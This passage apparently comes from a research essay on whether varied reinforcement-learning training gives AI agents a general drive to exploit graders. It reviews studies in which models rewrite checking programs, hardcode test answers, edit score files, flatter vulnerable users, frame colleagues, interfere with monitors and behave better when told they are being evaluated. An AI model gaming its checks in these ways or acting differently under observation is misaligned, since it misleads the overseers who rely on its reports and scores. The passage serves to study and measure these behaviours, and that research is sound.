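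The researchers conclude that training on all three domains produced more exploitation than training on any one. Their figures support this only for length bias, where the rate was 78.1%, compared with 52.3% for the specialist. For sycophancy and code gaming, the specialists exploited the scoring slightly more. The model trained on all three also had no unfamiliar domain left to be tested in, so its results can't show whether exploitation transfers. It would be better to train a model on two domains and test it on the third. If training on sycophancy and length bias together raised code gaming well above the 28.3% and 22.6% that each produced alone, that would show that adding the second domain increased transfer.

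The table also lacks a model trained by reinforcement learning with scoring that it can't exploit, so the rise in sycophancy might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from learning to cheat.

*Countdown-Code* provides a second test, within coding. Khalifa and colleagues first finetuned several models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on the number puzzles. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, one model cheated 4% of the time before any of this training and 41% afterwards. Another went from 3% to 38%.

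The form of cheating also changed. On the puzzles, the model that cheated most rewrote the checking program, while on HumanEval the models put the visible tests' expected answers into their code. The researchers infer that the models learned a disposition to exploit the scoring, not a particular trick. Penalising cheating during the puzzle training reduced one model's rate of cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%, which supports a link between cheating on the puzzles and cheating on HumanEval.

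All of this came from one kind of environment, so some spread can occur at a dose of 1. But HumanEval resembles the training in that the model again writes code to pass tests it can see, and Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether such cheating spreads beyond code. The results also depended on the finetuning stage. Without it, only two of eight models learned to cheat on the puzzles.

#### Replications with open models

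Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in its training environments also misbehaved in unrelated settings, for instance by sabotaging work. Two groups have since tried to get similar results with openly available models. Both found plenty of cheating but much less general misbehaviour.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models on programming contest problems that had three known loopholes. Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was concentrated in one or two tests. In one of the worst cases, the model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts but interfered with a monitoring system in only 4%. A second run of the same model with a different seed gave 39% and 10%. One of the comparison models, trained in the same environments with the loopholes closed, also drifted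 slightly towards misbehaviour. This made the effect of cheating less clear and shows why the Llama 2 experiment needed a similar comparison.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models had too few loopholes to learn from. With three, the simplest solution is to memorise each one, but with many, a general tendency to seek reward might be simpler. This is the diversity argument applied to ways of cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov trained their models on a much wider range of loopholes, yet the models scored close to zero on six tests of broader misbehaviour. This doesn't refute the suggestion, since the two studies also used different models, which learned about the loopholes in different ways.

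Tests of wider misbehaviour would miss a benign success drive, because an agent that works out what counts as success in every setting and pursues it has no particular reason to frame a colleague. These tests can also understate bad behaviour. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their most misaligned models that it was being evaluated, its misbehaviour fell by more than when they asked it to act ethically, though they caution that the samples were small.

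### A drive aimed at something other than the grader

An agent could have a strong general drive and a grader gap of zero. If it takes success to mean what the user asked for, it will write loops when users want loops, whatever the grader prefers. Measuring the user against the EU regulation as well would help reveal such a drive. However, the user-pleasing copy of gpt-oss-120b shows that even a drive researchers deliberately trained can be hard to detect when the original model leans towards the grader. The method also covers only the parties that researchers think to include.

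A more direct test of a unified success drive would reverse what counts as success in the task itself. Researchers could build two versions of the warehouse with the same commands and opening report. In the first, empty shelves would cost far more than unsold stock, and in the second, unsold stock would cost far more than empty shelves. The agent could learn which version it was in only from the results of its first few orders. An agent that relies on ordering habits should keep ordering similar amounts in both versions, while an agent with a success drive should soon order more in the first than in the second. The difference between its orders in the two versions would serve the same purpose as the grader gap, without requiring the agent to have any beliefs about graders.

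This test would miss a drive in an agent that couldn't interpret the early results, so researchers would have to compare agents of similar capability. It also wouldn't distinguish an agent that wants the grader's approval from one that wants to run the warehouse well, because both would change their orders. Researchers would need the grader gap to tell these agents apart.

Neither measure would identify an agent that pursues one fixed proxy everywhere. For example, an agent that always tries to accumulate objects might over-order in both versions of the warehouse and seem to have a single ordering habit. To detect such an agent, researchers could offer it choices between objects and points in several unrelated tasks, much as Brown and Young did with coloured shapes, and check whether it shows the same preference in each.

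## Separating a general drive from general capability

Agents trained in more environments usually become more skilled, as Zeng and colleagues showed with RLVE's puzzles, and a skilled agent does better on unfamiliar tasks whatever its goals. Skill also affects measures of what an agent pursues. To side with the grader, an agent has to remember what the grader prefers, notice that the preference applies to its current task, and be able to act on it. If varied training improves any of these abilities, the grader gap can widen with dose even if the agent's goals stay the same.

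### Skills that help everywhere

Planning ahead, tracking progress and recovering from errors help in almost any environment, and the drive model predicts the same curve for these skills as for a drive. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, the Llama model trained on four kinds of synthetic problem was more likely to solve a contest problem at least once in ten attempts than the one trained on real contest problems.

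Some of the gain credited to variety may come from more practice. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compared three training sets for agents that operate a computer: 3,000 recorded attempts from 10 environments, 3,000 from 80, and 6,000 from 80. Spreading the same number of recordings over more environments improved the score modestly, and doubling the recordings improved it much more. The agents learned by imitating a stronger model rather than by reinforcement learning, so the relative size of these effects might differ in the experiment proposed here.

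Better planning would also improve results on the two-version warehouse test, where the agent must find out from its early results whether empty shelves or unsold stock cost more. Researchers can run the test under three conditions, in which they state the costs, ask the agent to work them out, or do neither. An agent that adjusts its orders only when told or asked has the skill but doesn't use it unprompted. Suppose that a dose-16 agent orders 40 more units in the empty-shelf version than in the other when told the costs, and 10 more when left alone. For a dose-256 agent, the differences are 80 and 20. The second agent adjusts twice as much, but both agents, when left alone, make only a quarter of the adjustment they make when told the costs, so the extra variety has probably added skill rather than drive.

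### A floor below which no drive can show

*Physics of RL* argues that reward-seeking is always rewarded in training, but a footnote adds that the model must be intelligent enough and able to infer the reward. Below some level of ability, an agent might have a drive but be unable to act on it.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models of several sizes, with the same reward and training budget, on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. They counted an attempt as a cheat if it passed the flawed tests but failed nearly all of a complete set. They also showed every model the same cheating solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass while being wrong. The recognition score below is the share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions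 clearly and specifically.

| Model size | Recognition score | Attempts that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

The smallest model's low rate is poor evidence that it was more honest, because it could rarely explain how a cheat would work. Beigi and colleagues describe the pattern as threshold-like, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady increase.

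In the diversity experiment, extra environments could make agents capable enough to act on a drive they had at every dose, so the drive would seem to emerge as the dose rose. Researchers can check for this by telling each agent to do what the grader prefers and measuring the gap again. Suppose the instructed gap is 40 points at dose 16 and 85 at dose 256, while the uninstructed gaps are 10 and 34. Without instruction, the agents then show 25% and 40% of the gap they can produce. The difference between doses remains, but it is much smaller than the raw gaps suggest.

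### Recognising graders and tests

Training an agent on hundreds of scoring methods may make it better at recognising when it is being scored. This ability is usually called evaluation awareness, and research on it has mostly compared models of different sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size across four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) criticises that result for relying on only one or two sizes in a typical family.

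*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a broader comparison, found that model size had a weak effect on how well models told tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, models with up to 2 billion parameters scored close to 0.5. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, below an earlier human result of 0.819. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07, while instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. If training matters more than size, reinforcement learning in varied environments might well improve this ability too, but these studies didn't vary the number of environments.

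A model can recognise a loophole without using it. Beigi and colleagues copied a model that cheated on about 40% of attempts and continued training the copy with the complete tests as its reward. Cheating fell to 6% within 20 updates and later to 3%, but the recognition score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 updates they brought back the flawed tests, and cheating passed 25% within 22 updates, compared with 164 the first time. The model had kept its ability to recognise the loophole, and perhaps a readiness to use it. In another comparison, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model had the highest recognition score of those tested, 0.82, but cheated less than the other instruction-tuned models.

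Researchers should therefore measure recognition in every arm, for example by asking agents which of two answers a grader would accept. If recognition rises with dose and the grader gap stays flat, varied training has taught agents what graders accept without making them more likely to side with graders. If both rise, better recognition could still explain the wider gap.

### Larger models and the same dose

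Every arm in a series starts from the same model, so model size can't create a false dose effect within the series. Model size does matter when researchers compare series, because a steeper curve for a larger model may only mean that the model learned more from each environment.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) trained agents on a large pool of simulated tasks and found that the larger of two networks gained more when the pool grew. The paper suggested that large models overfit a small pool more easily.

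Recent results with language models are less consistent. *EnvFactory* trained models of three sizes on 50, 75 and 85 environments, and scores on a tool-use benchmark rose with the number of environments at every size. Training on all 85 raised the overall score by 3.5 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 6.7 for the 4-billion model and 4.2 for the 8-billion model. In *Cowork-Gym* (2026), the smallest model gained most. One training collection added 8.7 points at 9 billion parameters, 6.4 at 27 billion and 4.1 for a 35-billion-parameter model that uses only about 3 billion at a time. Both studies combined imitation with reinforcement learning, and *Cowork-Gym* tested only one dose, so its figures reflect the effect of training, not of variety.

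### Whether capable models exploit more

If exploitation always rose with capability, researchers could estimate the capability effect once and subtract it. The evidence doesn't support a general rule.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses four "vulnerability games", each an environment with a built-in loophole. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes them:

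- Requests differ in writing style, and a model can learn to behave safely only when the style resembles a test.
- A model grades its own answers and faces only occasional audits, so it can claim to be right every time.
- A summary earns reward for sharing words with a reference text, whether or not it is any good.
- A model submits code in a file that also contains its score, which it can edit.

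Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to, and their ordinary task scores sometimes held steady or improved. Student models also picked up the strategies by training on a capable teacher model's outputs. In several cases, strategies learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those copied from a teacher. IBM Research reports that more capable models exploited the loopholes more often. Its article calls the strategies broadly transferable, but the paper's abstract makes a weaker and safer claim, that transfer was "structured but limited".

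Task scores can stay steady while exploitation spreads, so they are a poor warning sign of it. They can also overstate skill, since an agent could inflate its neutral skill score by gaming the neutral tasks. Researchers should score those tasks with checks that the agent can't read or edit.

#### The model-size study

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens tested the effect of model size more directly in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026). They trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three conversational environments. A second language model played the users and rewarded replies that each user would like. Half of the users welcomed bad advice or political flattery, and the others were cautious or open-minded. One user, for example, wanted encouragement to take up smoking to stay thin. A model could earn reward by agreeing with that user or by giving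 a safe reply that asked thoughtful questions.

The researchers measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to the first group than to the second. They then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and model size. The correlation runs from −1 (larger models always exploit less) to +1 (larger models always exploit more).

| Environment | Exploit | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
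| Therapy Talk: a life coach and users with ongoing problems | Encouraging a harmful habit | −0.84 |
| Action Advice: a general chatbot and users considering something harmful for the first time | Encouraging them to do it | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Echoing the user's politics | +0.72 |

To find out why the sign changed, Eshuijs and colleagues altered Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the positive correlation. The correlation came close to the Therapy Talk value only after they also described the user's vulnerability in the prompt and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. They concluded that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs that a user wants approval.

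In Therapy Talk, safety training protected the larger models from learning to exploit users by making harmful replies so rare that reinforcement learning had few to reward. Size alone did not protect them, since two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

Behaviour before training also predicted the outcome poorly. Three of the Qwen models began with no difference between the two groups of users but ended with a large one. Matching agents on how much they exploit before training would therefore not make them equally susceptible. The study is limited because language models played all the users and the largest model was small by current standards. But it shows that extra capability could look like a growing drive or hide one, depending on the test. A diversity experiment should include some conflict tests with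 explicit warnings and some with only subtle cues.

#### Comparisons between finished models

Comparisons of released models are just as mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on long projects. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, and stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, though every model still scored lower on those. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate on ambiguous problems, though there were only nine of these.

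*EvilGenie* raises the possibility that cheating moved to harder problems instead of declining. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested cheated more as tasks got harder, which supports this. A more capable agent may therefore look more honest on a given task and still cheat as often on tasks that are hard for it.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a sibling model with extra reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time. Training can evidently change the cheating rate a lot without any change in model size.

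### Matching agents on skill

The most obvious remedy is to compare equally skilled agents. In an invented example, arms at doses 16 and 256 each train for 500 updates. The dose-16 arm scores 50% on the neutral tasks and has a grader gap of 10 points, while the dose-256 arm scores 62% and has a gap of 34 points. Researchers then train the dose-16 arm in its own environments for another 750 updates, until it also reaches 62%.

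| Arm | Updates | Neutral skill score | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose 16 | 500 | 50% | 10 points |
| Dose 16, trained further | 1,250 | 62% | 22 points |
| Dose 256 | 500 | 62% | 34 points |

At equal skill, 12 of the original 24 points remain, but the dose-16 arm has now had two and a half times as much training. In the o3 run that Højmark and colleagues studied, the grader gap grew with training, whether they measured it in percentage points or log-odds. The 12 points that the dose-16 arm gained could therefore come from its greater skill, from the extra 750 updates, or from both, so we can't conclude that capability explains half of the original difference and diversity the other half.

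The example still gives a range of 12 to 24 points for the effect of diversity. If skill caused the whole rise, diversity accounts for the remaining 12 points. If training time caused all of it, skill had no effect, so the comparison at 500 updates was fair and diversity accounts for all 24.

This range assumes that the effects add up and that extra training never narrows the gap. Under the drive model, the second assumption may be wrong, because long practice in a few environments can weaken the drive. If the extra updates lowered the gap by 6 points, the added skill must have raised it by 18 to produce the observed rise of 12, which would leave only 6 points for diversity. The extra training might also have given a slow-growing drive time to emerge at dose 16, in which case part of the rise to 22 would be due to drive rather than capability.

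Experimenters can partly separate skill from training time by looking for a period when the neutral score stays level while training continues, as LegoEnv's held-out scores did. A change in the gap during that period is unlikely to come from skill.

Matching at 62% may also be impossible, because the dose-16 arm may stall at 55%. Researchers can then match at a lower score by using an earlier copy of the dose-256 agent that scored 50%, which requires no extra training. That copy would have had fewer updates than the dose-16 agent, so training time would still differ in the same direction. The first copy to score 62% may also have reached that score by luck. Researchers can avoid this problem by using half of the neutral tasks to choose the copy and the other half to confirm its score.

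Two agents with the same average neutral score can also differ in how hard they find a particular conflict test. If cheating depends on difficulty, this could skew the comparison, so researchers should compare the agents on tests that both solve honestly at about the same rate.

### A sham arm

In medical trials, a sham treatment resembles the real one but lacks the active ingredient. In the diversity experiment, the active ingredient is the extra reward that a general drive earns, which is the skill gap, s − l, in the drive model. A sham environment would therefore keep the variety but set the gap to zero.

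One way to separate the two is to add instructions to every training task that state exactly what counts as success and which steps lead to it. An agent that works this out for itself then has no advantage over one that follows the instructions. Researchers would train a sham arm this way at each dose, then give it the same tests as the other arms, without the instructions.

Suppose the sham arms at doses 16 and 256 also score 50% and 62%, with grader gaps of 10 and 17 points. Variety and skill then widen the gap by 7 points without any reward for a drive, which leaves 17 of the original 24 points. Every arm received 500 updates, so training time can't explain the difference.

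This remedy would double the number of training runs, from 25 to 50 with five doses and five seeds, and someone would have to write instructions for 256 environments. It also works only if the sham arms learn the same skills as the real ones. Detailed instructions make tasks easier, so a sham agent may learn faster or may never learn to plan. It may also learn to follow whatever it reads about scoring, which could widen its grader gap. Researchers would have to check that s and l stay close throughout training, since both change as the agent improves.

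Random rewards would take fewer resources, but they would remove too much. Beigi and colleagues gave another copy of the cheating model a random reward between 0 and 1 for each attempt. Within 70 updates, its recognition score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15, roughly the level of an honest model, and its cheating rate fell to between 4% and 7%. A random reward gives a drive no advantage, but it also teaches no skill, so it can't show what skill alone would do.

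Training with the complete tests is closer to a useful sham control for exploitation, because it rewarded programming skill but not cheating. It wouldn't work as a sham control for a general drive to succeed, since an agent that wanted to solve the problem properly would still do well.

### Crossing model size with dose

A factorial design trains every model size at every dose. *EnvFactory* used a small grid of this kind but measured only skill. Three sizes, five doses and five seeds would take 75 runs, and the larger models would need more compute per run.

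Researchers can also match skill by using a larger model that reaches 62% at dose 16 after 500 updates, instead of training the dose-16 agent for longer. Its gap might be 14 points, compared with 34 for the smaller model at dose 256. The two matched comparisons have different weaknesses because one agent has had extra training and the other started as a different model. If both agents have gaps well below 34 points, skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

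Researchers can also plot each arm's grader gap against its neutral skill score. If the gap depended only on skill, arms of every size and dose would fall on one line. If diversity had its own effect, high-dose arms would lie above low-dose arms at the same skill.

Both comparisons assume that size changes only capability, and the study by Eshuijs and colleagues gives strong reason to doubt this. Its larger chat models differed from the smaller ones in both skill and how well their safety training held up. Using models with only pretraining would remove the difference in safety training, but larger pretrained models may still reason about success more often before the experiment begins. Researchers should measure how often models of each size do this at the start. If the small models are below the floor, they will probably show no drive at any dose, and most of the evidence would have to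 come from the larger models.

### Adjusting for skill statistically

The easiest remedy needs no new training. Researchers fit an equation that predicts each agent's grader gap from its dose and its neutral skill score, then use it to estimate the effect of dose at a fixed level of skill. But if every dose-256 agent is more skilled than every dose-16 agent, the data contain no equally skilled agents to compare across those doses, and the estimate depends on the form of equation the researchers chose.

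Adjusting for skill can also remove a real effect. A drive might improve neutral scores too, because an agent that works out what counts as success misunderstands fewer tasks. Suppose the drive adds one point of neutral skill for every two points of grader gap. Moving from dose 16 to dose 256 then adds 24 points of gap and 12 points of skill, as in the example. Agents at the same dose would also differ by two points of gap for each point of skill, so the equation would attribute all 24 points to skill and none to dose, although the drive caused both increases. Matching on skill can remove part of a real effect in the same way.

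Noise in the skill score causes the opposite error. Suppose skill explains all 24 points, but only three quarters of the variation in score among agents at the same dose reflects real differences in skill. The equation would then underestimate the effect of skill by a quarter and leave 6 points that look like an effect of diversity. Longer neutral tests reduce this error but don't correct for a drive that raises skill. The sham arms can help with that because agents in those arms gain skill without any reward for a drive, so they better show how much skill alone widens the gap.

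Trends over training also need careful interpretation. Beigi and colleagues found that a model's recognition score explained 77% of the variation across checkpoints in its misbehaviour on unrelated questions. They acknowledged that both rise during training, so a shared trend could produce the correlation. They noted that recognition rose about 45 updates earlier, but a common cause could affect one measure sooner than the other.

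In their other test, they identified patterns of activity inside the network that went with recognising loopholes, and removed them. Cheating fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems with no flawed test to exploit fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing a pattern linked to coding success lowered that accuracy to 44%, so in this model exploitation was at least partly separable from skill. The separation was imperfect, since removing the loophole patterns also reduced honest but incomplete solutions that satisfied the flawed tests, and more attempts failed. Researchers could apply the same method to agents at doses 16 and 256 and see whether the difference in grader gap shrinks while neutral skill holds steady.

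## Why a jump alone does not show a drive

Suppose the agents' grader gaps stay near zero up to a dose of 64 and then leap at 256. The leap alone would not show that a general drive took over. The drive model predicts a critical diversity, but a stock of habits can also produce a steep S-shaped curve, as in the coverage model. Networks without goals can produce one too. The clearest cases are small networks that only predict numbers or labels. When researchers train them on more and more tasks, they switch from remembering those tasks to solving new ones.

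### Thresholds in networks that only predict

If a language model's input contains a few English words with their Italian translations, followed by another English word, the model can often translate that word without any change to its weights. In-context learning is this ability to learn a task from examples in the input.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how in-context learning depends on the number of training tasks. They used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. Each example paired eight random numbers with an answer, which was the sum of each number times its weight, plus some noise. The network read up to 16 examples of one task and had to predict each answer before seeing it. The researchers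 varied the number of different weight lists in training but kept the total number of training sequences at 128 million, which corresponds to the equal-total budget in the diversity experiment.

They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. One is a memorizer, which stores every training task and averages their answers, giving more influence to tasks that better fit the examples so far. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the new task's weights from the examples alone and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero to allow for noise. Suppose each task has a single weight, the training tasks had weights of 2 and −1, and a new task has a weight of 1.2. After three noise-free examples with inputs 1, 2 and 1, the memorizer's estimate is 2, the nearer of the two training weights, and ridge regression's is 1.15. For an input of 3, the memorizer predicts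 6.0 and ridge regression predicts 3.5. The correct answer is 3.6.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizer, doing as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression, and they did much better than the memorizer on new tasks. Their scores on the training tasks became slightly worse than the memorizer's, so the networks had learned a general method even though memorizing would have given a better training score.

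Performance changed smoothly as the number of tasks grew. A threshold appeared only when Raventós and colleagues gave the networks more sequences per task. Below about 16,000 tasks, the extra sequences made the networks more like the memorizer, and above about 33,000 they made them more like ridge regression. The researchers inferred that the smooth change would become a sharp jump if the number of sequences per task were unlimited.

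The threshold also depended on factors other than diversity. It roughly doubled with each doubling of the number of weights per task, reaching about 66,000 tasks at 32 weights. A smaller network switched somewhere between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps a network's parameters small, lowered the threshold but worsened performance. A jump at dose 64 in one language model would therefore give little reason to expect one at 64 in another.

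### Explanations that need no goal

#### A ratio of tasks to dimensions

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, worked out the transition mathematically for a simplified transformer. They measure the gap between the network's error on new tasks and its error on training tasks, which is large for a pure memorizer and zero for ridge regression. The gap depends on the diversity ratio, κ, the number of training tasks divided by the number of weights in each task. In the limit of very long inputs and very large training sets, the gap is proportional to 1 − κ when κ is below 1, and zero from κ = 1 onwards. If the gap is 100 for a κ close to zero, it is 50 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.9.

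A ratio of κ = 1 matters because 100 weights define a space with 100 dimensions, so with fewer than 100 training tasks, some directions in that space never occur in training. Physicists call the change at κ = 1 a phase transition, but the curve has a kink there, not a jump. Outside the limit, the kink disappears and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ as κ grows.

In the experiments by Raventós and colleagues, a ratio of 1 would mean eight tasks, about 2,000 times fewer than the threshold they reported. The two groups trained their networks differently. Raventós and colleagues measured which way extra practice moves the network, while Lu and colleagues measured how much worse it does on new tasks. A "critical diversity" is therefore meaningful only together with the measure that defines it.

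#### Different learning speeds

A natural explanation for the switch is that the network runs out of memory. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, tested this on a task with two possible solutions. They generated a set of random items and randomly labelled each one +1 or −1. The network saw 100 labelled items and then an unlabelled copy of one of them. It could answer by remembering the item's label from earlier training, or by finding the matching item in the input and reading its label. Only the second method works on new items.

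The networks memorized when the set had far fewer than about 10,000 items and looked up the answer when it had far more. The switch happened because the memorizing and look-up parts of the network learned at different speeds. Both parts contribute to the same answer, so as the memorizing part improves, it leaves less error for the look-up part to learn from. If memorizing finishes first, the look-up method never forms. Limited memory did not explain the switch, because the memorizing part could learn every set the researchers tried, from 500 to 50,000 items.

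The time needed to memorize grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. The time needed to learn the look-up method didn't depend on the number of items in this way. Above some threshold number of items, learning the look-up method therefore takes less time than memorizing. The theory also predicted that this threshold would grow as the input length to the power 1.43, and the measured power was 1.41.

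This race closely resembles the one in the drive model, but the general solution here is a procedure for matching items, not a goal.

According to the theory, networks near the threshold split into two groups because the time needed to learn the look-up method depends exponentially on how strong that part of the network is at the start. Small random differences can therefore determine whether a network learns the method. In runs with about 250 seeds close to the threshold, nearly all the networks either learned it fairly early or never learned it.

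A seemingly harmless change to the training data also moved the threshold. When every input contained equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, the threshold was much higher, and with many seeds the network never learned the look-up method. In the original data, random imbalances between the labels had made it slightly useful, early in training, for the network to use the labels in its input. Training environments could differ in similarly small ways, for example in how often reading the instructions leads to an easy first reward.

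In larger networks, capacity may matter as well as speed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) identifies two thresholds. At the first, memorizing becomes slower than learning the general method, as Nguyen and Reddy found. The second probably arises because the network can represent and retrieve only a limited number of separate tasks.

#### A trade-off between fit and simplicity

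Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explained the switch as a trade-off. A memorizer fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. The researchers assumed that training favours simple solutions at first and gives more weight to fit as evidence accumulates. They calculated the log-odds that a network acts as a memorizer instead of a generalizer:

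η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK^β

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorizer fits the training data than the generalizer does, and ΔK^β is how much more complex the memorizer is, adjusted for the network. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the network's behaviour. A sigmoid turns η into the memorizer's share of the network's prediction, and the generalizer supplies the rest.

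In an invented example, the fit term stays at 6 while the complexity term rises with the number of tasks, from 2 to 10 in steps of 2. The memorizer's log-odds fall in equal steps from 4 to −4, but its share falls unevenly, from 98% to 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. Most of the drop happens in the two middle steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a classification task like Nguyen and Reddy's, and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn. They fitted only its three constants, and it predicted the outputs of trained transformers very well, explaining an average of 97% of the variation in regression.

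The two accounts differ on agents near a threshold. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, one network can be half memorizer and half generalizer, whereas Nguyen and Reddy found almost no networks in between. An agent with a moderate grader gap would therefore fit the formula better, but neither account covers whether the agent has a goal.

In both accounts, the general solution can be temporary. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the fit term keeps growing with training, so the memorizer eventually replaces the general solution unless the two fit the data almost equally well. The time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of documents generated from a mixture of topics. Above a threshold in diversity, the general solution appears first and lasts longer as diversity increases, but a specialized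 solution eventually replaces it.

Researchers disagree about whether networks trained at high diversity keep a general solution as training continues. Raventós and colleagues found that longer training moved networks above the threshold closer to ridge regression, and that quadrupling the training of their small networks didn't change the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on the urn task drifted slowly towards memorizing, even at high diversity. Agents could do either. If they drift towards memorizing, a dose-response curve from the end of training might show a jump only because the low-dose agents had already lost a general solution that the high-dose agents would lose later. Plotting the curve again from copies saved earlier in training would show whether this had happened.

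### Jumps on tasks outside the training range

Raventós and colleagues drew their test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that networks without goals can also jump on test tasks outside the range of training. This weakens the possible objection that a jump on such tasks would be better evidence of a drive.

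They used regression tasks with ten weights and treated each task as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. Training tasks came only from a cap around one pole. A cap of 15° is a small patch, and one of 180° is the whole sphere. With caps below about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, which no training task had come close to. With noisy data, this change happened at about 135°. An ideal predictor that assumed every task came from the cap could not have done this, because its estimates would always stay inside the cap.

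In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, which is more of the task space than the angle might suggest. Coverage alone doesn't explain the result, though, because with three weights the same cap covers only 75% and the transition still came at about 120°.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks with different combinations of cap size and number of tasks. Networks trained on few tasks mostly memorized them. Networks trained on many tasks from a small cap solved new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap solved tasks everywhere. Similarly, training an agent on more environments of the same kinds may never produce the transfer that more kinds would.

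A theoretical analysis, *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), also derives transfer to regions that could not appear in training. But more diversity isn't always better. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extended the simplified transformer to training and test tasks that emphasize different directions. Adding training tasks steadily reduced the test error when the two matched well, but when they matched poorly, the error could fall and then rise, or rise from the start. A dose-response curve in which performance falls may therefore reflect a poor match between the training pool and the test tasks.

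Unlike the warehouse task, Goddard and colleagues' main test tasks all had the same form as the training tasks, a weighted sum of inputs. Goddard and colleagues cite studies in which transformers mostly failed when the relationship between inputs and answers changed, or when the new tasks were orthogonal to the training tasks. They suggest that the kind of change matters as well as the amount of diversity. The mechanisms in these small networks would explain a jump on tasks of a familiar form more easily than a jump on tasks with a new structure.

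The networks provide some support for part of the drive hypothesis. A network that acts like ridge regression infers from its input which rule applies and then uses it, much as an agent with a success drive would work out what counts as success. It does this even though memorizing would give a better training score. This makes it more plausible that varied training can replace many specific answers with one general method. But the network can't infer the right rule and then pursue something else, so no conflict test could show what it is aiming at.

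### How scoring can create a jump

A jump can also come from how researchers score a task. Suppose a warehouse task takes 20 steps, each step has to be right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^20.

| Success per step | Whole task completed | Average steps before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
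| 70% | 0.08% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |

If these rows are agents at doses 4, 16, 64 and 256, skill per step rises by at most 10 points from one dose to the next. Yet the number of completed tasks stays almost flat up to dose 16 and then rises sharply. In 200 attempts, the agent at dose 4 would most likely never complete the task, so it would get the same score as an agent with no skill at all. The average number of steps before the first mistake rises much more evenly.

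Researchers have debated this problem for language models in general. As Lu and colleagues recount, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and others proposed that in-context learning emerges abruptly and unpredictably as models grow. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenged this in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023), arguing that the ability develops gradually when measured suitably.

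However, changing the score doesn't remove every jump. Nguyen and Reddy's networks produced a single label, so there were no steps to multiply together, but the networks still split into two groups.

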